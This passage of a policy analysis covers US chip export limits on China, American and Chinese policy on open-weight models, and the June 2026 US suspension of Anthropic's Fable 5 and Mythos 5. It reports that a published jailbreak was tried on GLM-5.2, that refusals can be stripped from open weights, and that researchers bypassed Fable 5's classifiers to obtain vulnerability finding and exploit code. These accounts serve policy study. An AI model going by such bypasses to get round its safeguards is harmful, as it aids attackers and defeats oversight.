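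The limit on shipments is a ratio, like the one in the Washington Naval Treaty, which allowed Japan 60 percent of the American tonnage. Nvidia may ship China up to half as many H200s as it has shipped to American customers, so each further sale at home raises the ceiling. American companies can also buy Blackwell chips, so China's share of all computing power would be well below half. Unlike China, Japan agreed to its limit, and it got a promise about American bases in return.

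Other motives affected the terms. The promise that American customers would not have to wait protects them from shortages, which a government might want to do even without a rival. The 15 and 25 percent payments don't address either the danger of what the chips make possible or the loss of an American lead. They suggest that in 2025 the administration thought it was giving up little. But shortages and revenue cannot explain why BIS compared the two countries' computing capabilities.

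### Weapons, cyberattacks and repression

BIS has always given other reasons too. In 2022 it said China was using advanced computers to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, speed up military decisions, and track its citizens without regard for their rights. In 2023 it added that advanced chips could train models useful for cyberattacks. These reasons concern what the chips can do, so if they drive the rules, the rules should track how dangerous those uses are.

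Weapons design fits worst as an absolute reason, one that would apply whichever country had the chips. China has had nuclear weapons since 1964, and American officials do not object to Britain or France designing theirs on American chips. They fear a stronger Chinese military. The way BIS measures chips is also poorly suited to limiting weapons design. Engineers simulate nuclear explosions mainly with 64-bit numbers, while AI companies train models with numbers of 16 bits or fewer. BIS scores each chip on whichever type of number gives the highest result, which for AI chips is almost always a short one. The limit therefore tracks a chip's usefulness for AI much more closely than its usefulness for designing warheads. BIS is right that AI models also help with weapons design, but they help with nearly everything else as well.

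A commenter in 2023 objected that Chinese weapons mostly use older chips made in China. BIS conceded that this was true of some weapons but said the most advanced ones, and the supercomputers used to design them, needed better chips. When asked why civilian buyers should suffer, BIS said that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which removes barriers between civilian companies and the armed forces, makes it hard to tell who will end up using a chip. That is a good reason to refuse all buyers, but it is hard to reconcile with the H200 policy, under which BIS accepts an exporter's assurance that the buyer is not military.

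Cyberattacks are a better case, because a dangerous hacking model is a threat whoever trains it. With fewer chips, Chinese companies may train fewer such models, and several of these companies publish their models' weights. Johnson writes that placing AI chips under arms-embargo rules reflects growing concern about hacking and the design of biological weapons. But the passage he quotes from the rule describes the aim as making it harder for companies from certain countries "to train advanced SI models". SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI. A Chinese laboratory gets no more chips for testing its models thoroughly and keeping the weights secure, and American companies are allowed to train hacking models on as many chips as they can buy. The rules also do little to stop attackers from using a finished model, since eight H200s are enough to run one the size of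 DeepSeek's V3.

Concern about repression partly explains the limits. BIS added Chinese police agencies to its blacklist in 2019 over abuses in Xinjiang, and it cited human rights when it decided in 2022 to presume that it would refuse licences. But it treated Saudi Arabia's repressive government more leniently, which suggests that repression was not the main concern. Saudi Arabia needed a licence for advanced chips from 2023, but BIS presumed that it would approve one and explained the requirement by the risk that chips would reach China. Surveillance cameras and face recognition also run well on chips far below the limit.

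A limit meant to hold a danger constant should fall as better software lets the same chips do more. BIS instead raised the level at which it would consider a sale rather than presume refusal, from a TPP of 4,800 to 21,000. It cited American technological superiority and chips already on sale in the United States. It did not argue that defences had improved, which might have justified a higher limit.

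### Whether the limits work

Supporters of the limits first cite Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips and had never been money. China also makes few substitutes for these chips. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make no more than 200,000 that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated in December 2025 that the best American chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's best, and would be 17 times as powerful by late 2027.

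Critics such as Graylin and Rosenwasser reply that the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed under the limits, and that China has built substitutes for the chips it lost access to. In the British government's tests, the lag of open-weight models on cyber tasks shrank between 2025 and mid-2026, which gives the critics some support. Huang said in October 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

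Critics predicted from the start that the controls would help Chinese chip designers. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* set out their argument in 2022. It said that Chinese designers needed more customers to match Nvidia, but could not attract them because Nvidia's chips were better. By cutting off Nvidia's sales, the United States would give Chinese designers those customers. BIS acknowledged the risk in 2023. It said it had targeted "key gateway items" that China needed but did not make, and would adjust the controls as Chinese production developed.

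Supporters and critics of the limits disagree partly because supporters mostly count chips while critics mostly compare models. A Chinese company can produce a good model with fewer chips by writing more efficient software, training on the outputs of American models, or renting chips abroad. A chip shortage is a bigger problem when millions of customers want to use the model, or when the developer wants to run thousands of copies at once to do research. China could therefore be a few months behind in the quality of its best model and much further behind in how much work its models can do.

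The strict limits that supporters want have not been in place for long. Chinese companies could buy the H800 until late 2023 and the H20 until April 2025, and they could legally rent better chips abroad until November 2026. The narrow gap between Chinese and American models therefore shows that limits with loopholes did not stop China from following closely, but it can't show what strict ones would have done or how close China would be if it had bought chips freely. Nvidia's lost market share is also weak evidence for the critics, because Beijing told companies not to buy chips that Washington was willing to sell.

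There is good evidence that the limits have made computing power scarcer and more expensive in China, and that they have not kept Chinese models far behind. It is harder to say whether they have sped up Chinese chipmaking, since Beijing was already funding its own chip industry years before 2022.

### An obstacle or something to trade

The limits could make it harder to agree on AI's dangers, because they add to Beijing's suspicion that American safety proposals are meant to contain China. They also give Beijing a reason to distrust the tools an agreement would need. Some senators want the Commerce Department to track AI chips after export, and a system that could locate chips would help to verify a limit on large training runs. But China has already accused Nvidia of building security flaws into its chips, and it would be unlikely to accept American tracking as neutral inspection.

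However, because China wants the chips, the United States could offer to relax the limits in a negotiation. This could serve the same purpose as the money Sweden offered for the Nordic bank. If a pact on dangerous models froze the two countries roughly where they are, China would gain less than the United States, and more chips might persuade it to sign. Chips also suit gradual exchange because a seller can deliver them in batches and stop if the buyer breaks its promises.

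Washington has already traded the limits for economic concessions. Lutnick linked the H20 to magnets. In November 2025 the United States suspended for a year a rule extending its blacklist to subsidiaries of listed companies, and China suspended new controls on rare earths, the metals that go into magnets. Each side wanted to relieve its own factories, and neither asked for anything on AI safety. The remote-access rule appeared on the day Trump left for Asia to meet President Xi Jinping at the Shenzhen summit, so officials evidently didn't think a meeting required them to hold it back.

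Trading chips for safety promises becomes harder the more the United States cares about staying ahead of China, as opposed to what the models can do. If it wants the largest possible lead, every chip it sells in return for a promise reduces that lead, so it would sell only if it feared the danger more than it valued the lead. The offer also becomes less valuable to China as Huawei improves, which is a reason to bargain early. But if McGuire is right that Huawei is falling further behind, American officials can expect more bargaining power in 2027 and have a reason to wait.

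### The six tests applied

The 2022 and 2023 rules go together in the table because the second mostly closed gaps in the first.

| Test | Rules of 2022–23 | H200 licences, January 2026 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Relative: China's military growth and plan to lead in AI | Unclear: trade talks and lost sales | Relative: Chinese companies were renting chips abroad |
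| **Target** | Relative: China, and countries that might supply it | Relative: China and Macau | Relative: companies based in China or other embargoed countries |
| **Line** | Unclear: a fixed level of performance | Relative: older chips, and half of American shipments | Unclear: a fixed amount of computing power |
| **Foreign availability** | Relative: aimed at what China could not make | Relative: sell enough to discourage substitutes | Relative: press other countries to stop evasion |
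| **Condition** | Relative: no limit on American computing | Relative: no limit on American computing | Relative: no limit on American computing |
| **Terms** | Unclear: nothing offered | Relative: a ratio that favours the United States | Unclear: nothing offered |

No entry in the table is absolute, and the only earlier case where that is true is the 1972 freeze on missile launchers. The target and condition tests are weak evidence for any export control, but the United States also has no matching domestic limit on how many chips American companies may use or what they may train with them.

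The line test works badly for Sullivan's policy because it assumes that a government worried about its lead will move its limit as the frontier moves. A government that wants the largest possible lead can instead fix the limit and let its own industry pull away. The fixed limits of 2022 and 2023 therefore don't show whether the aim was to keep a lead or to prevent danger. The two aims could be distinguished only when the government raised the limit.

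## Open-weight models in American and Chinese policy

American chip limits make it harder for Chinese companies to train models, but they don't affect a model that a company has already trained and published. Most of the best Chinese developers publish their models' weights, while the best American ones keep theirs closed. Chinese developers therefore give away much of what they make, even as the United States tries to hold China back, and both governments have had to decide how far to allow such releases.

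### Why nobody can undo a release

A developer that publishes its weights gives up control of every copy, and UK AISI points out that the loss is permanent. If the developer later publishes a safer version, the old copies still work.

Refusals built into an open-weight model offer limited protection. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded GLM-5.2, which Z.ai had released on 16 June, and ran it on their own servers. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers used a published "jailbreak", a prompt designed to get around refusals. But it never refused any of ten exploit-building tasks that stated no malicious purpose, and it answered sensitive biological questions more often than American models did. CAISI treats these results as a lower bound on misuse, since anyone who has the weights can remove the refusals.

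Other developers can also build on a released model. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 solely by training GLM-5.2 further, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. One of the company's tests, ExploitBench, gives a model known flaws in the Chrome browser's code and scores how far it gets towards taking control. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent. Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding flaws but had not meant to make it so much better at exploiting them. GLM-5.2's weights were already public, so another team with enough chips and suitable training tasks could have tried the same thing. Testing a model before its release cannot fully show what others will later build from it.

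### Why openness suits the country that is behind

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May 2026 that China had only five percent as much computing power as the United States and was two years behind as a result. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, argue that publishing weights helps to make up for this shortage. Users run the models on their own machines, and developers around the world improve them for free. Having a model's weights also lets Chinese chip designers adapt their hardware to it, which reduces reliance on Nvidia's software. According to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*, a US congressional advisory body similarly concluded that openness let China innovate close to the frontier despite its lack of computing power.

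Openness also helps Chinese companies win foreign customers who do not trust them. Many companies sell access to a model through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the developer's computers. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said Americans would not accept an API from a Chinese company, so such a company had to make its models open to enter their market. A bank that downloads the weights can keep its data on its own computers, and the developer cannot cut off the bank's access.

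A country that is behind gives its rival little by publishing its models, because the rival already has better ones. Publishing may also draw customers away from the rival's companies, which charge more. If the leader published its best model, the follower could close the gap in a day. China's openness therefore doesn't show that its government is indifferent to who is ahead.

### American policy, from marginal risk to country of origin

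In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, published the US government's first thorough study of whether to restrict open-weight models. The agency assessed marginal risk by comparing open weights with closed models and other existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, and recommended that the government collect evidence, evaluate it and remain able to act.

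This test reflects an absolute concern, since it applies to a model from any country. But it can miss a danger that grows in steps. In tests by UK AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24 percent. A government that compared each new model only with the best one already public might approve one eight-point rise after another until models reached a level it would have refused to approve in one step. The test also makes one country's decision depend on another's. In 2024 the American company Meta made some of the best open models, so the US government had some influence over what was already available. By 2026, what was available depended mostly on Chinese companies.

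In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required companies to get a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, more than any known open model had used at the time. The rule exempted published weights, as American export law has generally exempted published information, including most encryption source code since 2000. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best published one.

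The limit would therefore have risen as open models improved. An American company with a closed model just above the limit would have needed a licence to send the weights to a data centre abroad, but it would no longer have needed one if another company, even a Chinese one, had published a stronger model. A moving limit seems to fit a relative concern, but it also fits a concern about marginal risk, because stealing a model adds little danger when the thief could download a better one.

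*The Open Weight Paradox*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, calls the rule largely symbolic because of these exemptions. It quotes officials' judgment that the benefits of publishing open weights without a licence "currently outweigh the risks". Just Security argues that export controls on open models would leak anyway, and that officials should assess each model's risks and choose a suitable form of release. Case-by-case assessment seems a better response to danger than a rule based on secrecy alone, though it works only before publication. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, two days before it would have taken effect.

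The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 went further and encouraged open models. It let developers decide whether to publish their models, but promised to help researchers and smaller companies get computing power. Officials argued that open models could become global standards in business and research, so the United States needed leading ones of its own. This argument for openness concerns America's position relative to other countries. The plan also aimed to prevent the misuse and theft of American technology, which is hard to do when developers publish very capable models.

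### The argument over a ban

Chinese model releases in 2026 changed the debate in Washington. In June the Commerce Department briefly put export controls on Anthropic's newest models because of their hacking abilities. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day, promising borderless access, and Lawfare describes the timing as deliberate.

By July, after Moonshot released Kimi K3, people in Washington were discussing whether to ban open models from certain countries or require labels showing a model's origin. Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and more than 20 other companies published a letter against a ban on open weights, according to CEPA's *America's AI Advantage Depends on Competition and Compute*, and OpenAI signed it days later. The signatories rejected the charge that Kimi was built on stolen material and wanted the law to treat theft separately from distillation, the common practice of training one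 model on another's outputs. Some signatories profit from open models wherever the models come from, because users still need chips and data centres.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned in August that open models with cyber skills close to the best available would probably make the threat grow much faster. His warning is consistent with his company's signature, since one can think a release dangerous and still doubt that a ban would stop criminals from downloading the model. In September Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

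On 20 November, the Republican chairmen of two House committees, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report making the fullest official case against Chinese models. Over seven months, their committees had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The House Homeland Security Committee found that American companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the best, and that the United States had no competitive open alternative at that price. The chairmen compared this with Huawei's telephone equipment, which small American carriers kept buying after a congressional warning in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it.

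The chairmen argue that Beijing uses cheap models to make foreigners dependent and will raise the price later. They note that Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They also cite reports that Beijing might restrict foreign access to its best models. They therefore count both openness and possible closure as risks. These concerns are consistent if China is using openness to win customers it means to exploit, but almost anything Beijing does would then confirm the suspicion.

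Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative, a list of the AI components in each product, and regular testing of Chinese models. Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the recommendations would also bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. This ban could protect an American power company from using a model with a hidden flaw, but it would not stop an attacker from downloading GLM-5.3 and using it against that company.

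The distinction matters because the chairmen cite GLM-5.3's hacking ability as evidence that the problem is serious. If that ability were their main concern, they would also want strict limits on publishing an equally capable American model, since attackers could remove its safeguards too. Their proposed bans depend on who made a model rather than what it can do. Their fear of hidden flaws is partly an absolute concern, because such flaws would be unwelcome from any supplier, but American courts and inspectors at least have authority over an American developer.

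A June report by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2026), shows how easily the two concerns blend. It recommends judging Chinese AI in absolute terms, by what it can do, as well as by how far it trails American AI. That is a better measure, but a concern about dangerous capabilities would also apply to American systems. The report's concern about dependence on Chinese technology is about the two countries' relative positions, however the models are measured.

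### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights within days. American and British testers assessed the model's cyber skills before the release and published their results on 23 July. They ran only some of their usual tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. Their estimate of its overall cyber ability therefore came from ExploitBench alone and was less certain than their estimates for other models.

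Kimi K3 trailed the best American models but did better than GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model on cyber tasks. In the simulated attack on a corporate network, it got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best models. The network had no active defenders, and the attacker was not penalized for setting off alarms, so that one success applies only to small, poorly defended companies.

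The testers switched off the outer safeguards on the American models to measure their full ability. They did not need to do this for Kimi K3, because its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The version criminals would get was therefore much closer to the version tested than it was for the American models. A gap in ability can understate the danger from the weaker model if the public can use all of its ability but only part of the stronger model's.

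Neither the US nor the British government had authority over Moonshot, which published the weights on 27 July. The US government might have pressed Hugging Face, the American website that hosts them, not to do so, but copies would probably have remained available elsewhere. CAISI tested GLM-5.3 in September and called it the most cyber-capable open model yet, as Fasano and colleagues note. Three US security agencies issued a joint advisory that month, which the House committees later used. In a July report, British testers treated the lag between closed and open models as time to prepare, during which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar ones without safeguards.

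The Chinese government could have stopped Moonshot, but it let the release go ahead four days after the test results appeared. If it mainly wanted to know whether Kimi K3 created a new danger, the results gave it little reason to object.

### What would make Beijing close its models

If Beijing is mainly concerned with what models can do, it should close them when they become dangerous, whoever is ahead. If it is mainly concerned with who is ahead, it should close them when China leads and would lose by sharing them. Companies might also close their models to earn more money, without a state order.

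A country's models often become more dangerous as its lead grows, so the most useful cases are those where a country has dangerous models without a lead, or the reverse. GLM-5.3 was dangerous by the standard Anthropic had applied to Mythos Preview, but Chinese models as a whole were still behind. The government let Z.ai publish the weights after the two-week delay. This fits the view that Beijing restricts models because of who is ahead, and counts against the claim that it closes them as soon as they become dangerous.

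Chinese officials may have considered the dangers of open-weight models and concluded that they add little risk to China. A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that few people have enough computing power to use such models at a scale that would threaten the country, and that the United States has stronger models anyway. This argument about marginal risk is a good one for the United States. It is weaker for criminals, who can do harm without attacking on the scale of a state, as the breaches of South Korean banks suggest.

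In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) gives another reason for waiting. Chinese experts told him that if AI produced an unexpected danger, the Americans would probably meet it first. A follower can watch what goes wrong and close its own models in time. That works if the danger is easy to see and the follower is several months behind, but not if the follower has already published a model with the same hidden ability, because it cannot recall the copies.

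### From Xi's speech to the draft controls

On 7 July Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. The strictest option was to bar public release. Officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) attributes the meetings to concern about cyber capabilities. Jamison, in *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* (2026), thinks Beijing was guarding a strategic advantage. The timing fits FDD's explanation better, because the report came three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, when no Chinese model led overall. But Jamison's explanation fits a law against leaks and theft, which mainly protects secrets, and a government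 can value its technology before it has the lead.

Ten days later, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai to "encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Many foreign commentators took this as a promise to keep Chinese models open. Webster points out that Xi turned next to the need to ensure "security and controllability", and ended by calling for better measures against loss of control. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's (ASPI) *The Strategist*, adds that "open source and openness" is a slogan from 2017, before there were large language models to publish. The slogan can cover research, data and chip designs, so Xi could honour it while keeping the best models closed.

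On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of 14 of them and restrict the other 26, and that the Commerce Ministry called the revision routine and not directed at any country. The public could comment until 15 November, but exporters had to register certain transfers immediately.

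Some provisions of the draft fit an absolute concern, about what AI can do. They would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for finding vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The ministry said it partly wanted to prevent misuse, such as software that could write its own malicious code and attack critical infrastructure. But the provisions apply to exports and do not limit what the Chinese state may develop for itself.

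Other provisions are meant to protect Chinese technology. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes proposed limits on models near the top of the rankings. A high rank is a poor measure of danger, because a model can be excellent at mathematics or translation and still be bad at hacking. The models near the top also change as others improve. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), published in the state newspaper Global Times, cites Chinese analysts who said the country had gone from importing technology to exporting it as well, and had to stop core technologies from leaving.

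AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that Beijing's draft rules exempt access through APIs, websites and apps, as well as technology already in the public domain. GLM-5.3 would therefore stay available. A new open model containing restricted technology might need approval, though open-source exports would get simpler licences. Exempting APIs makes sense as a safety measure, because a developer that sells access can monitor its customers, and it also protects the companies' income. It makes less sense if Beijing wants to deny foreigners the use of its best models, though the rules would still keep them from copying how those models work.

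### Companies with their own reasons

ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba published most of its Qwen models but sold the most powerful ones, including the top models in the 3.6 and 3.7 series, only through its API. In January 2026 Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba between engineers who wanted to publish everything and managers who wanted the API revenue. On 19 July Alibaba said it would publish Qwen 3.8.

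This is hard to explain as a response to danger, because a company that had closed its models for safety would be unlikely to publish a newer one months later. It is also hard to explain as guarding a national lead. Webster thinks the most likely reason is business. Alibaba has a large cloud service and can earn money from customers who use its computers, while a start-up short of chips gains more from attention and outside investment. According to the ASPI article, Xi's speech two days earlier probably brought Alibaba back to openness. Both explanations may be right, since Alibaba also followed Moonshot in asking outside firms that host its models for a share of their revenue.

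The Chinese start-ups have mixed motives too. Technicians at Moonshot told the ASPI author that their research team preferred open models, while the marketing team wanted closed ones because they bring in more revenue. Z.ai kept its flagship closed in 2024 but switched to open models after DeepSeek's success. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of about $7 billion and was worth about $65 billion by mid-July, although its 2025 revenue was only $105 million. Investors may have had many reasons for valuing it so highly, but a company with that valuation has little need to earn much from each model yet.

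So far, commercial interest explains which Chinese companies publish their models better than either of the government's possible concerns does. The companies have this choice because the state tolerates it. A closed Chinese model is therefore weak evidence about Beijing's motives unless officials ordered the company to close it.

### Will the openness last?

Webster expects Chinese officials to intervene only when they see security risks that they cannot reduce in other ways and that outweigh the benefits of openness. Even a demonstration that a model could help someone make a pathogen might lead to better filtering of training data or stronger refusals rather than a ban on publishing. He suspects that foreigners keep predicting a clampdown because of their own theories about how Chinese leaders should see the danger.

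CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) is more doubtful. It argues that openness and security will become harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier, and that without reliable tests, officials may misjudge a model that then spreads worldwide. Another CNAS article described the October draft as a possible shift away from open weights. The ASPI author expects many Chinese models to stay open, but expects the government to be less willing to share a frontier model of unprecedented power, particularly if China overtakes the United States.

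Webster, CNAS and ASPI disagree mainly about what would make Beijing act. Webster emphasises risks that the government cannot manage, CNAS stresses the growing difficulty of managing them, and ASPI focuses on the value of keeping a future lead. All three accept that some models may remain open. The draft controls seem to me to fit ASPI's forecast best, because they would put some technologies out of reach without ending open publication. Webster's caution has also held up, since GLM-5.3 did not lead to a general ban.

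Cheung and Wang describe a more detailed version of this mixture. At a roundtable held by China's Supreme People's Court in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed dividing technology into three tiers. Developers would register the release of basic technology with regulators. Frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment, and technology central to national security would normally stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would bar the publication of any model that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, or whose parameters, once published, could help find flaws in computer systems. Huang's restrictions are based on danger, while Chen's could be based on either danger or national advantage, depending on what officials consider central to national security.

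### The six tests applied

The table covers the American weight rule, the House chairmen's proposals and China's draft controls. It omits the NTIA report and the Action Plan because they set no limits.

| Test | US weight rule, January 2025 | House proposals, November 2026 | China's draft controls, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | Mixed: fear of misuse and of rivals' military gains | Mixed: stronger hacking models and reliance on China | Mixed: misuse and the loss of core technology |
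| **Target** | Mixed: licences worldwide, with easier terms for close allies | Relative: Chinese models | Unclear: exports to any country |
| **Line** | Unclear: it rose with the best open model | Unclear: origin decides, with no limit on capability | Mixed: malicious code, but also high-ranking models |
| **Foreign availability** | Unclear: relaxed when a better model was public | Relative: work with allies and build a substitute | Unclear: public technology is exempt |
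| **Condition** | Relative: no limit on American use | Relative: more American open models | Relative: no limit on China's own use |
| **Terms** | Unclear: nothing offered | Unclear: nothing offered | Unclear: nothing offered |

Beijing's reasons for restricting models could become clearer when it applies its controls. If officials refuse a licence to a middling model that is good at building exploits, they are responding to danger. If they approve that model but hold back a better one with no special hacking or biological skills, they are protecting a lead. If the best model is also the most dangerous, refusing to license it would reveal very little about their reasons.

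## Government control over the release of frontier models

A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers can switch the model off after release, so a government with power over the company can make it do that. In June 2026 the US government used that power against Anthropic, which withdrew its two newest models three days after launching them. Officials worried about a weakness in the models' safeguards, but their order divided users by nationality.

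### The order of 2 June

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, he had pulled an earlier version over concern that it could make the United States less competitive in AI.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave officials 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking and a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the classified process to decide which models are covered. Under the framework, a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", and could help choose those partners. They would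 include operators of critical infrastructure, which could use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems before attackers had access to the model.

Trump added that nothing in this part of the order authorized mandatory licensing or approval of new models. In a social media post quoted in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*, the White House said it was not overseeing all new models, because that would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation."

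Early access for defenders is a response to danger, but Trump also wrote of enhancing "our global AI dominance", and the review could serve either purpose. The NSA protects American networks and spies on foreign ones, and a month's early access to a model that can hack would help it do both.

### Three days on the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of partners for defensive security work. Fable's safeguards included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, as a margin of safety.

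Accounts differ on whether the government agreed to the launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that Anthropic tested Fable 5 with the government and received its approval, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Axios reported that the administration tried and failed to stop the release, according to 9to5Mac.

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick wrote that officials saw a risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia and other countries would use the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties.

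He did not explain the evidence. In Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that evening, the company said it understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon researchers had found it and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities that it should have declined to look for. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability.

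Lutnick's letter left Americans free to use both models. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so the company switched the models off for everyone.

### How much danger the bypass added

Anthropic then tested whether other models could do what Fable 5 had done in Amazon's report. It found that several weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. It also found that every model it tested could reproduce the one piece of attack code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the year before. If these findings are correct, the bypass added almost no risk. Anthropic was defending its own product, but on 14 June more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

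On 18 June, four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability, and whether the department had judged all models by the same standard (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, gave a partial answer at a House hearing in July. Asked about a press report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House, he said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call", according to S&P Global (2026).

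Officials could have made a better argument in public by saying that a small hole in the safeguards might be an early sign of a larger one. Anthropic showed that this bypass unlocked little, but it also said that the underlying model was better at hacking than any other, and it expected someone eventually to find a universal bypass, which would unlock a wide range of the model's abilities. However, Anthropic pointed out that every company's safeguards have small holes, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

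### From one company to two

Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June. He let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to its own foreign staff and to a list of American organizations that run or defend critical infrastructure, including their foreign employees. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, remained unavailable.

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 the same day but released it only to a small group of partners, at the request of the two White House offices responsible for cybersecurity and science policy. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. According to Quartz (2026), 20 partners got access at first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI complied, but its *Previewing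 GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders and others who needed them. The company had found that the model could identify bugs in Chrome and Firefox but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, and the models were available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. Government testers examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extremely strong. In return, Anthropic promised to look for security risks and fix them, to work with the government on procedures for these and future models, and to report malicious activity (Sobhan,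 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its promises or circumstances changed.

GPT-5.6 followed on 9 July, after further government tests. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quotes a White House official who denied that the government had approved anything: "No such permission is required or granted." But OpenAI had waited about two weeks, evidently acting as if it needed permission.

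### Why the order sorted people by nationality

Lutnick's letter applied to a criminal in Minsk but not to one in Ohio, though both could misuse a hacking model equally easily. On its face, this suggests a relative concern, about who is ahead rather than what models can do. His legal grounds suggest the same. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two: a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

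But the order was badly designed for keeping ahead of China. It shut out all foreigners, including British banks and Anthropic's own Canadian engineers, and Mayer Brown found no precedent for requiring a licence for every foreigner worldwide on these grounds. Officials may have feared, as they did with chips, that a Chinese agency would get access through a front company in a friendly country, but such an agency could also use one registered in Delaware.

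The simpler explanation is that export law was the only power officials could use within an afternoon. No federal statute let them stop an American company from releasing a model to Americans, and ten days earlier Trump had said he did not intend to create such a power. The Commerce Department, however, can tell a single company by private letter that it needs an export licence, and Kessler told Congress that this does not require the agreement of the State, Defence and Energy departments. It was doubtful that even this power applied here, because the department had long held that using software remotely is not an export. On 23 June an American legal technology company with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

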